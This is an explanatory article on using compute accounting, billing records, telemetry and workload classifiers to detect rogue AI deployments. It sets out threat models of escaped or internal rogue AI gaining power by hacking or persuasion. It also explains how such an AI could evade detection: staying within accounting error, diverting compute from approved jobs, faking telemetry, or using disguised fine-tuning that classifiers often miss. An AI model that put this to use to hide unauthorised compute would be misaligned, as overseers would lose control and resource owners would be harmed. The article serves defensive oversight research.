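# Compute accounting and unexplained resource use as signs of rogue AI activity

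## What is compute accounting, and why might it reveal a rogue AI?

Compute accounting means estimating how much computing power, or compute, a customer or computing job has used. AI governance researchers developed it to check on companies that train very large AI models. It might also help find an AI system that is running without anyone's permission. A model runs only on chips, and somebody owns those chips, meters them and pays for their electricity. If the chips are busy and no authorised job accounts for the work, the owner has good reason to investigate.

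*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for watching compute rather than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because people can easily copy and share them. Hardware is physical, and large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Engineers can also measure how much work the chips do. However, Sastry and colleagues had companies and governments in mind, and they recommended excluding small-scale computing from such oversight, which could therefore miss a rogue AI that uses little compute.

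### Chips, models and tests

An AI chip is a processor suited to AI work, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Engineers measure that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or more coarsely in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

A trained model consists largely of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers, usually on many chips working in sync. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. Storing the copy takes only disk space, but every answer it produces takes chip time. A rogue AI therefore needs inference for as long as it is active, but it needs training only if it tries to change itself or build a successor.

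Telemetry is the stream of measurements that machines report about themselves, such as chip load, memory use and network traffic. A test based on telemetry should be reported with two figures. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a test that flags everything catches every real case. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that detects at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, on simulated data and with an operator who makes no attempt to hide.

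A rogue AI is an AI system that acts, or uses resources, without permission from anyone entitled to give it. The term covers a coding agent that uses a few chips overnight without approval as well as a system that tries to seize power. Where the system runs matters most for compute accounting. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates two cases in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model copies weights to an outside server and keeps running by paying for compute or stealing it. In the other, a "persistent rogue internal deployment", it runs without authorisation inside the company.

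A developer might be able to find a rogue internal deployment in its own compute records. Anthropic lists broad monitoring of compute use among its defences against such deployments, but rates it a weak one. Its summary of defences against a copy running outside the company omits compute-use monitoring. This is unsurprising, because the useful records would belong to a cloud company or to the owner of whatever machines the copy had broken into.

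### From customers' training runs to rogue AI

Compute accounting usually means the measurements and techniques for estimating how much compute a customer has consumed on a particular cluster, a group of chips that can work as one system. This definition comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts accounting with workload classification, or inferring what kind of job is running, such as training or inference. A customer who rents a cluster for a month could use the same total compute for one large training run, several small ones or a public chatbot. The total still puts an upper limit on how much compute any single job used on the cluster that month.

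The term is slightly older. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work from 2020 and 2022.

Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to help governments enforce rules on AI developers. Their main example was a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. They mention a runaway AI only in passing, in a table of powers that cloud companies might use, which includes disabling an uncontrollable system that behaves like a computer worm. Baker and colleagues then applied the idea to international agreements under which one state would check on another's data centres.

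Using compute accounting to look for rogue AI is a later extension. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) included billing anomalies and unusual purchases of compute among the traces an AI outside human control might leave. They drew on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and they say they had no confirmed incident to test their framework on.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a study of workload classification, considers a cloud tenant who disguises a job from the company that owns the chips, and a hardware operator who disguises one from an outside regulator. In both cases, people know what they are running and misreport it. When a rogue AI is hiding the job, the owner of the chips is more likely to be a victim and has every reason to measure their use accurately. But the AI may have enough access to the machines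 to alter the measurements.

Heim and colleagues were looking for very large training runs, which are conspicuous because they are long and steady. An escaped agent would mostly use compute for inference, as it reasons and acts. Bollinger and colleagues see this as an opportunity for detection, because the most capable agents have to send each step of their reasoning through a small number of cloud providers. They call that traffic the most reliable structural point of detection now available. Monitoring it is less effective against a model that runs on its own local hardware, and they concede that outsiders see less as agents move there.

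A harder problem is that compute accounting may miss one of the two threats that Bollinger and colleagues describe. The first is an agent that escapes its original environment and gathers resources by itself, using compute that nobody assigned to it. The second is a system that an institution has deployed legitimately and that drifts beyond its intended purpose. This system may use only the compute budgeted for it, in which case the accounts would show no discrepancy. Bollinger and colleagues think the drifting system deserves attention sooner, since it requires no capability that AI does not already have.

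### The formula

In its simplest form the estimate is one multiplication:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × share of peak used

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second under ideal conditions. The share of peak, or utilisation, is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100%, for instance because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory.

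Take 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Run them for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40% of peak:

1,000 × 2.6 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

That is about a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the executive order, and it amounts to 720,000 chip-hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the continuous power draw of that many H100-class chips at about one megawatt.

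The owner of a cluster can easily establish the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed, but utilisation is harder to determine. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming, with about 50% common in training. For the 1,000 chips above, 1% utilisation gives 2.6 × 10²² operations and 90% gives 2.3 × 10²⁴, a roughly ninetyfold difference for the same bill.

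Heim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of estimate. A theoretical estimate assumes a utilisation rate and needs little more than billing data, so it is mainly useful for setting an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the hardware, such as the load on each chip. Theoretical estimates can be quite loose. Heim and colleagues say that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough.

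Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the chips. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, presents hardware-based and parameter-based methods as the two approaches to estimating training compute ("parameters" here means weights). A common rule of thumb for the parameter-based method is six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Having both methods is useful here because the hardware-based method can measure what the chips did, while the parameter-based method can estimate what an authorised job should have needed.

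### Unexplained use

Unexplained use is measured compute minus the compute that authorised work accounts for. Baker and colleagues treat this comparison as part of compute accounting, and say declared uses should ideally add up to 100% of the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar check, in which every job has a verified receipt and the receipts add up to the data centre's capacity. In practice, some compute will remain unexplained. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator would argue that this remainder is too small to carry out a violation.

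Suppose that the only authorised job on the 1,000-chip cluster was to train a model with 75 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that job accounts for 9 × 10²³ operations, but the chips did 1.04 × 10²⁴. The difference is about 13% of the total, or roughly what 130 of the chips would do in the month. It could come from a rogue AI, but it could just as well come from a crashed run that somebody restarted from an earlier point, or from an experiment that nobody wrote down.

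The example assumes that the owner has measured utilisation. An outside auditor might have only the chip-hours. For that case, Baker and colleagues describe estimating how many chip-hours the job should have taken by dividing the declared operations by the chips' peak speed and by an assumed utilisation. At 40%, the training run accounts for 625,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours. If the auditor assumes 50%, it accounts for only 500,000, and unexplained use rises from 95,000 chip-hours to 220,000 even though actual use is the same. Baker and colleagues want auditors to assume a high figure, because undeclared work could go unnoticed under a low one. They accept that an honest but inefficient operator may then be unable to account for all its chip-hours.

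Chips often save memory during training by repeating calculations instead of storing the results, so even a direct count of operations can exceed the number the job theoretically requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that illicit work could be hidden in the difference.

The subtraction could find a rogue AI only if its unauthorised job stood out from the error in the estimate of everything else, and that error grows with the cluster. An uncertainty of 5% is 50 chips in a cluster of 1,000 and 5,000 in a cluster of 100,000. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for violations that use thousands of chips for months, where errors of this size matter less.

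### Two routes to power, four kinds of evidence

How an AI tries to gain power affects what traces it leaves in compute records. On the cyber route, it breaks into computers and takes data, money or compute. This can directly create unexplained use, because the victim's machines do work the victim never ordered or a stolen account runs up charges its owner does not recognise.

On the persuasion route, the AI influences people who then act, vote, pay or grant access. Somebody consents to what it gains, even if they are badly informed, and compute that a persuaded person has paid for looks like any other customer's.

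Four kinds of evidence could bear on either route. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses most of them together, as ways for regulators to see what chips are doing. Usage records (bills and telemetry) provide the figures for the formula and the data for workload classification. Identity records come from know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is and who is behind the account. They matter when the amount of compute is ordinary but the buyer is not who it appears to be.

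The signs of stolen computing are known from ordinary computer security. Companies have long dealt with cryptojacking, the use of someone else's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. More recently, they have also faced LLMjacking, the unauthorised use of someone else's access to a language model at their expense. A rogue AI on the cyber route would be doing something similar, and defenders might catch it in the same way without suspecting an AI.

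The remaining kind is power, which is a crude measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. But power can be measured independently. Kimpson and colleagues chose a meter on the whole facility so that a regulator would not have to trust the operator, and such a meter could be equally useful to an operator who no longer trusts the software on its own machines.

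## How much computing would each route need?

An AI on the cyber route could work from one server, which rents for about $750 a day. The same server could write 20 short replies to each of a million people in a little over three weeks. Either route needs far more compute only if the AI works on a much larger scale or trains a successor. These estimates are rough and assume round numbers where no published figure was available. But a training run for a leading model uses thousands of times as much compute as one server, so even a tenfold error would leave a large gap.

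### One server, then a thousand

We assume that one copy of a large model fits on a server with eight H100 chips. A bigger model would need two or more such servers and cost proportionally more. According to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median on-demand price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour in November 2026, so renting eight costs about $750 a day.

Prices vary a lot. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an index price of $2.82 an hour per chip, or about $540 a day for the eight-chip server. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists an Amazon price of $47.76 an hour for all eight chips, or nearly $1,150 a day. An AI that steals the server pays none of this, but the price is a fair guide to what the victim loses.

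Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the H100 at 700 watts in its chip-sales data, so eight chips draw up to 5.6 kW. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling also need electricity. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, which implies more than 11 kW in total for these eight. Part of that is cooling, so 10 kW is a reasonable round figure for the server and its share of the networking, or about as much as eight average American households use.

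One copy of the weights can serve many agents at once. If the server produces 5,000 tokens a second in total and each agent writes 50, the server can run a hundred agents in parallel.

Rogue AIs could do a lot of hacking with one server. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that tasks in which a model reasons or acts as an agent use several to tens of watt-hours each. At 20 watt-hours per task, one server could complete 12,000 a day. These are short tasks, with only four to six calls to the model, and breaking into a company would take much more work. But even if a break-in took as much work as 1,000 of these tasks, the server would need only two hours to do it.

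If the AI ran 1,000 such servers, with 8,000 chips in total, they would cost about $750,000 a day and draw 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle as the largest operating site, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, the electrical capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. The servers would use about 1% of that capacity, or about the same share of the next largest site, Colossus 2, which has about 946 MW.

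Outsiders' estimates are too coarse to detect a difference of 1%. Epoch AI expects its figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle means an error of up to 300 or 400 MW. The figures also describe how much power a site can draw, and sites do not always run at full capacity. Outsiders might also miss a separate building for the thousand servers, since Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 MW or more.

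Ten megawatts is an even smaller share of the world's AI computing, less than a thousandth of the tens of gigawatts that Ostrovsky estimates for mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or the equivalent of 8,000 H100s about every nine hours.

However, 8,000 chips could be hard to get. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings in early November, and SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. In a tight market, a buyer would probably have to negotiate an order of that size with a salesperson. Scarcity may also make theft easier to notice, because an owner with a queue of waiting jobs will want to know why the chips are busy.

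### Persuading a million people

Suppose that an AI talks to one million people and sends each of them 20 replies of 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. The total is:

1,000,000 people × 20 replies × 500 tokens = 10¹⁰ tokens

At 5,000 tokens a second, one server would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Renting it for that long would cost about $17,400, or less than two cents a person.

The AI could also buy the replies from a company that sells access to a model. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, they would cost $100,000. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, links to a report of a lower price, $2 per million tokens, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The replies would cost $20,000 if that price covered the text the model writes, but providers usually charge more for that text than for the text it reads. At these prices, renting a server would cost more per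 reply than buying at $10 if the server were idle more than about five-sixths of the time.

The speed of 5,000 tokens a second is the least certain of these assumptions, but it can be checked against published energy figures. A 10 kW server running for 23 days uses about 5,600 kWh, or 0.28 watt-hours for each of the 20 million replies. Ritchie gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6 watt-hours for a text query. Ostrovsky estimates around 0.6 watt-hours for a reply from a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At 0.6 watt-hours a reply, the server would need 50 days instead of 23 and would use about 12,000 kWh, a little more than an average American household uses in a year.

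A large provider would hardly notice the volume. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products in May. The whole persuasion campaign is about one part in 320,000 of that, or eight seconds of processing. Rijo reports that traffic only from developers and businesses that plug Google's models into their own software had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October. At that rate, the campaign's 10¹⁰ tokens would take 19 seconds.

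The campaign would not stand out among individual customers either. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion tokens in the previous year, and that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each used more than a trillion. The campaign's ten billion tokens would be a tenth of the lower threshold.

These comparisons somewhat understate the computing a persuader needs, because the model also has to read the conversation so far before each reply. If each person writes messages of 100 tokens, the model reads about 116,000 tokens per person over the 20 replies and writes only 10,000. Reading takes less hardware time per token than writing, since the model can process existing text in parallel and providers can reuse stored work. But if a provider counts every token read or written, the campaign comes to about 126 billion tokens.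 A single account with that volume would rank among the 2,000 or so enterprises Pichai cited, although Google would still process it in about four minutes.

### What would change the estimates

The table applies the same assumptions to larger jobs. The long-reasoning row is based on a model writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, and the training row is based on chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

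| Activity | Servers and time | Power | Rent at $3.92 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a large model | 1 for a day | 10 kW | $750 |
| Short replies to a million people | 1 for 23 days | 10 kW | $17,400 |
| The same replies with long reasoning | 21 for 23 days | 210 kW | $366,000 |
| Short replies to a billion people | 1,000 for 23 days | 10 MW | $17.4 million |
| A thousand copies | 1,000 for a year | 10 MW | $275 million |
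| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 4,000 for 90 days | 40 MW | $270 million |

With long reasoning, persuasion takes 21 times as much energy, or nearly 6 watt-hours a reply. That is towards the low end of Ritchie's range for reasoning and agent tasks, so the true multiple could be several times higher. Even then, the campaign would need far fewer than a thousand servers.

The number of people matters at least as much. An AI seeking help from 1,000 well-placed officials or employees could use long reasoning for all 20,000 replies and finish in about 12 hours on one server. A persuader can therefore save computing by talking only to the small group of people with the most access to give.

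A smaller model needs less computing, roughly in proportion to the number of weights it uses for each token. If it uses a tenth as many, the million conversations take a little over two days of server time. Some models can run without a data centre. Google's Gemma models are small enough for local devices, and Pichai said that people had downloaded them more than 900 million times. Running a model on a privately owned device leaves nothing in a cloud company's records. Such a model is generally less capable, though, which probably matters more for breaking into a well-defended network than for writing a persuasive message.

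The cost and the hardware needed also fall over time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, the $100,000 campaign would cost about $11,000 after one year. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents also grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A rogue AI doing the same amount of work would therefore have needed less hardware at the end of that year, and its work would have taken up a much smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents.

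Meanwhile, ordinary use is becoming more compute-intensive. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per query has fallen massively, while much more energy-intensive uses are growing in popularity. Many paying customers now have AI reason autonomously for long hours, which might have looked odd in itself a few years ago.

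An AI that buys inference has no chips of its own, so its electricity use and chip load are part of the provider's normal business. The evidence that remains is an account with a token count and a bill. Bollinger and colleagues expect that as models gain ability by reasoning for longer when they are used, the theft of weights will become a less central concern and what an agent does with purchased access will become a bigger one.

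A large operation would stand out in such an account, although a small one would look ordinary. At full speed, the thousand servers would produce about 430 billion tokens a day. Buying that output at $10 per million tokens would cost $4.3 million a day, nearly six times the rent for the servers. The account would pass a trillion tokens in less than three days, a total that only about 500 of Google's cloud customers had reached in a year.

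The AI might use several accounts or run as several agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent could call copies of itself through a provider's interface, and that methods for detecting this are lacking. They think compute providers could be important partners in overseeing agents, specifically in large-scale deployments.

### Why training stands out

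Training a successor could be by far the largest job. Ostrovsky estimates that recent training runs for leading models each took around 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the thousand servers would need about a year for one such run. To finish in 90 days, the AI would need about 4,000 servers, with 32,000 chips drawing 40 MW.

Persuasion would take far less computing. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot response takes about 100 trillion operations, so 20 million responses would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the training run.

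Building a successor could take more computing than the final training run alone, because developers rarely get a model right the first time. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if past trends hold, the largest runs could soon use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. An AI with 8,000 stolen chips would have about a three-hundredth of that. It might need less computing than these figures suggest if it knew more efficient methods than human developers do, but it would need a very large improvement to train a successor on a few servers.

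The chips in a training run also have to exchange results repeatedly, which creates heavy traffic between them. Ostrovsky notes that companies could link several data centres by fibre-optic cable and train across them. This would divide the electricity use between sites but would not reduce the total work, and the sites would still have to communicate.

Copies running inference don't need to be in one place, because each server can answer requests by itself. A thousand servers could be in a thousand places, each with a different owner who sees only 10 kW of power use. A handful of copies would be harder still to find, because even someone who added up all the owners' records would be looking for tens of kilowatts among tens of gigawatts.

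Some training runs are small, however. Adjusting a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of new text takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. One server running at 40% of peak speed would take about two days, although a model of this size might have to be spread over several servers for a shorter time. An AI that slightly changed its own behaviour could therefore leave about as small a trace as one that only talked to people.

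### Compute used and compute taken

Persuasion takes little compute, and so does hacking from one server, so the amount of compute used distinguishes small operations from large ones but not one route from the other. An AI that stayed small on either route would use too little to notice in any regional or global total.

The cyber route is easier to detect at this scale only if the AI steals the compute. A company that has never rented AI chips would have good reason to question a new charge of $750 a day. The operator of a 1,000-chip cluster might miss the same theft, since eight chips are well within a 5% error in the accounts. A persuaded supporter who rented the server for the AI would expect the charge.

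## What can usage records show?

Usage records show fairly well how much compute an account or job has used, but are much less reliable for showing whether anybody approved the work. Unless any use at all would be suspicious, somebody has to compare the usage records with a list of permitted jobs, which a different organisation may hold.

### Who sees what

The account holder sees a bill that typically lists the machine type, hours and charge. An agent that buys access to a model instead of renting chips adds a smaller charge to the bill. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could write more than 5 million tokens a day, costing around $75. That is a tenth of the daily rent for an eight-chip server, and a company that already pays for AI tools might not question it.

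The cloud provider has the widest view of the hardware. Heim and colleagues sort the data available to providers into five categories, drawing on interviews, privacy policies and other public information.

| Category | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, card details, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes, to charge customers | Hardly or not at all |
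| Cluster | Power, traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single computer | Load on each chip's cores and memory | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, training data | No | Does not apply |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. They generally design their services so that they cannot inspect a customer's code and data.

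Billing records are probably the most useful usage records against a rogue AI. An AI that has taken over a customer's machines may be able to edit any log stored on them, but the provider keeps its own count of the hours used. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that each provider's records cover only its own customers and miss chips that companies run on their own premises.

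An AI developer is best placed to determine what a given amount of compute was used for, because it has information that its cloud provider does not. Its job queue lists who asked for which chips, its quotas set how much each team may use, and its inference logs can record what people and agents asked the models to do.

The seller of model access sees the number of tokens, the time of each request and the key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. It may also keep the text, but it often can't see what the agent does with the answers. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can work on files on the customer's computer while a model in the cloud does the reasoning. Some sellers also let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs, though they presumably still record the token count because they need it to charge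 the customer.

### A ledger for 100,000 chips

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips and tries to account for every chip-hour. The chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, which the developer might divide up like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,440,000 | 60% |
| Serving customers | 600,000 | 25% |
| Research jobs | 240,000 | 10% |
| Idle, broken or restarting | 96,000 | 4% |
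| Unexplained | 24,000 | 1% |

In the last row, a 1% error is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all day, which would cost about $94,000 a day at the rental price used earlier. As 125 eight-chip servers, they could send 20 short replies to each of a million people in about four and a half hours. The same chips would need nearly eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a 1% error could hide a lot of inference but not the training of a leading model.

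A single server would be much harder to detect. It has 0.008% of the chips, so the developer's totals would have to be accurate to about one part in 12,500 for it to stand out.

Keeping the ledger for longer helps if the errors are random. If the daily total is typically wrong by 1,000 chips, and each day's error is independent of the others, the average over 100 days will typically be wrong by only about 100 chips. An AI that used 1,000 chips throughout would then be obvious. But a research team that never logs its experiments also leaves the same gap every day, which averaging can't remove. Averaging over 100 days could also leave a rogue AI running for that long before anyone detects it.

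Comparing the records chip by chip would work better than comparing totals. The developer could check whether the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, had placed a job on each busy chip. It would then have a list of 1,000 particular chips to investigate instead of a 1% discrepancy. Even one busy server with no job would appear on that list. This requires load measurements from every computer, which a developer with its own cluster should be able to collect.

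The comparison works only if the AI cannot alter the records. An AI with enough access to the scheduler could give its own work a job number. A developer that rents its chips can guard against this by comparing its ledger with the cloud provider's bill, since the AI would have to tamper with another company's systems to make the two agree. A developer that owns its data centre gets no such bill and would need another independent measurement, such as a power meter.

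### What developers report about their own compute

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a much less formal arrangement. It considers a rogue internal deployment of Claude Opus 4.6, which could be a complete copy with its own chips or a program with special access to a model that is already running. One defence is "broad-based compute-use monitoring", which Anthropic rates as weak both here and in its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

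Anthropic's reasoning is mostly about what its staff might notice. Chips that can run inference are extremely valuable, so many employees might notice unwanted use of them and investigate. A moderate number might notice a high volume of unwanted requests through a privileged account. The entry doesn't mention routinely comparing chip-hours with approved jobs, and it gives no detection rate.

Relying on complaints from colleagues who want the chips is fairly reasonable. If 1,000 chips went missing during a shortage, somebody waiting for them would probably complain. Eight chips might go unnoticed for much longer, and a program that sends requests to a model already in use takes no chips away from anyone in particular. Anthropic also treats rogue deployments lasting less than a few days as a different threat, and doesn't list compute monitoring among the defences against it.

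These ratings are from early in the year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, but had raised its estimate to low by August.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

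80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how David Rein looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic. He found that models had expansive permissions and that some cloud jobs were outside the company's monitoring, which bears directly on compute records. He also found the models very bad at key parts of starting a rogue deployment, although that describes the models of early 2026.

A cloud job that escapes monitoring would probably still appear on a bill. Checking bills against approved jobs could therefore reveal some activity that a developer misses when it mainly monitors what its agents write. It would not catch an agent that misuses an approved job.

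### An AI inside an approved job

When an AI diverts compute from an approved job, the usage records still list an owner and a purpose for every chip-hour, so they show no unexplained use. Suppose a team has permission to train a model on 2,000 chips for ten days, and an AI diverts 2% of the compute. The AI gets the equivalent of 40 chips, or five servers. The training run finishes about five hours late, and the engineers would probably blame a faulty machine.

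To find the diverted 2%, the team would need to know how much compute the job should have taken. This is possible for a routine job it has run many times on the same hardware, but much harder for research, where nobody knows the right figure in advance.

Agents make the expected figure even less certain. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that developed a phone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Partway through, without being prompted, the agent reorganised its work and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. If a manager had set its budget from the early costs, the agent could then have spent nine-tenths of that budget on something else without going over.

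The same applies to an agent with an allowance of tokens. If it spends some of them on a purpose of its own, the key is still valid and the total is still within budget. Most of the evidence would be in the record of what the agent did. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested looking for changes in an agent's tool use, such as running code continuously while saving less of its work. An organisation could see this in its own logs, but its compute totals might not change.

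### Working out what a job is doing

Telemetry may help if the hidden work differs in kind from the approved job. Workload classification has worked well for some years on jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their jobs.

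Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari carried out such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The jobs included 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 were activities such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

Once a second, the researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: processor load, memory load, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the job and reveals nothing about the code, weights or training data. The classifier then labeled each 30-second stretch using features such as how regularly the readings rose and fell.

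Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training. Its detection rate was 98.9% and its false-alarm rate was 3.1%. Five-second stretches gave almost the same accuracy. Accuracy on undisguised jobs was above 99% whenever Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a chip model they had left out of its examples.

The pattern over time mattered. In a separate test on one type of chip, 101 of 286 inference setups fell within the training range on a standard measure of how much arithmetic a chip does for each piece of data it fetches. A single reading of that measure would not have been enough to distinguish those setups from training.

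Disguises worked at first but mostly stopped working as the classifier saw more of them. Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. A classifier trained only on honest jobs missed some disguises completely, but after training on examples of a disguise, it caught every job that used it. Disguises of a kind the classifier has never seen are a more realistic test. It caught 95% of these on average, as long as the people designing them had no access to the classifier.

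The researchers designed two families of runs with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The retrained classifier caught an average of 87% of runs in one family and 43% in the other, without being trained on examples from the family being tested. Runs in the harder family made small adjustments that change few of a model's weights. The low detection rate for these runs makes a rogue AI harder to find, because an AI with only a few servers could run that kind of training.

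Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so disguising it means doing less of it or spreading it over more time. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes disguise uneconomic for the largest models, though they have not yet measured how much the most effective disguises slow training. Large jobs were also easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once.

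The experiments used at most eight chips, all made by Nvidia, and left out servers that answer many users at once, which handle much of the ordinary inference at a model provider. The 98.2% figure may therefore not hold in a large data centre. Heim and colleagues had raised similar doubts about earlier classifiers, because researchers usually test them on jobs they set up themselves.

### When the readings may be false

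All these results assume that the telemetry is genuine. Rahman and Tajdari note that someone with enough control over the software could return false values. They would want protected hardware to take and sign the readings. A rogue AI that has rented a machine would usually lack that much control, because the cloud provider runs the layer underneath, but an AI with administrator rights at the company that owns the chips might have it.

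*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect whether a chip is in use without relying on the chip's own readings. The tester sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is also running something else. On an older Nvidia chip, one kind of puzzle took an average of 19 seconds alone, 33 seconds alongside a small language model and 52 seconds alongside a larger one. The times vary a lot by chance, so the tester has to send many puzzles. On an H100, the time for a puzzle made of the matrix arithmetic that AI models rely on rose from 2.3 seconds to 4.7 seconds alongside the largest model tested.

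In their other method, the tester fills 60 GB of the chip's memory with random data and asks questions about it at unpredictable times. If another program has pushed the data into the host computer's slower memory, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. The chip in this experiment had 96 GB, so a 48 GB model did not fit beside the test data and caused a delay. A 9 GB model did fit, so the test would be unlikely to reveal it.

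The puzzles use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test barely does either, but it occupies most of the chip's memory. Both methods therefore seem best suited to chips that are supposed to be idle. Monfared and colleagues do not give detection or false-alarm rates. Even a reliable result would show only that something was running, not what it was or who had started it.

### Telling authorised inference from unauthorised inference

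Training and inference use hardware differently. During training, a chip runs the model forwards to get an answer, then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. When several chips train together, they also exchange results at regular intervals. These patterns affect power use, memory use and network traffic, so a classifier can use those measurements to recognise training.

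A server that runs the same model at the same load will produce much the same hardware readings whether the requests come from paying customers or from a rogue agent. Nothing on the chip measures whether somebody gave permission, so even a classifier that identified workloads from these readings with perfect accuracy could not determine whether they were authorised.

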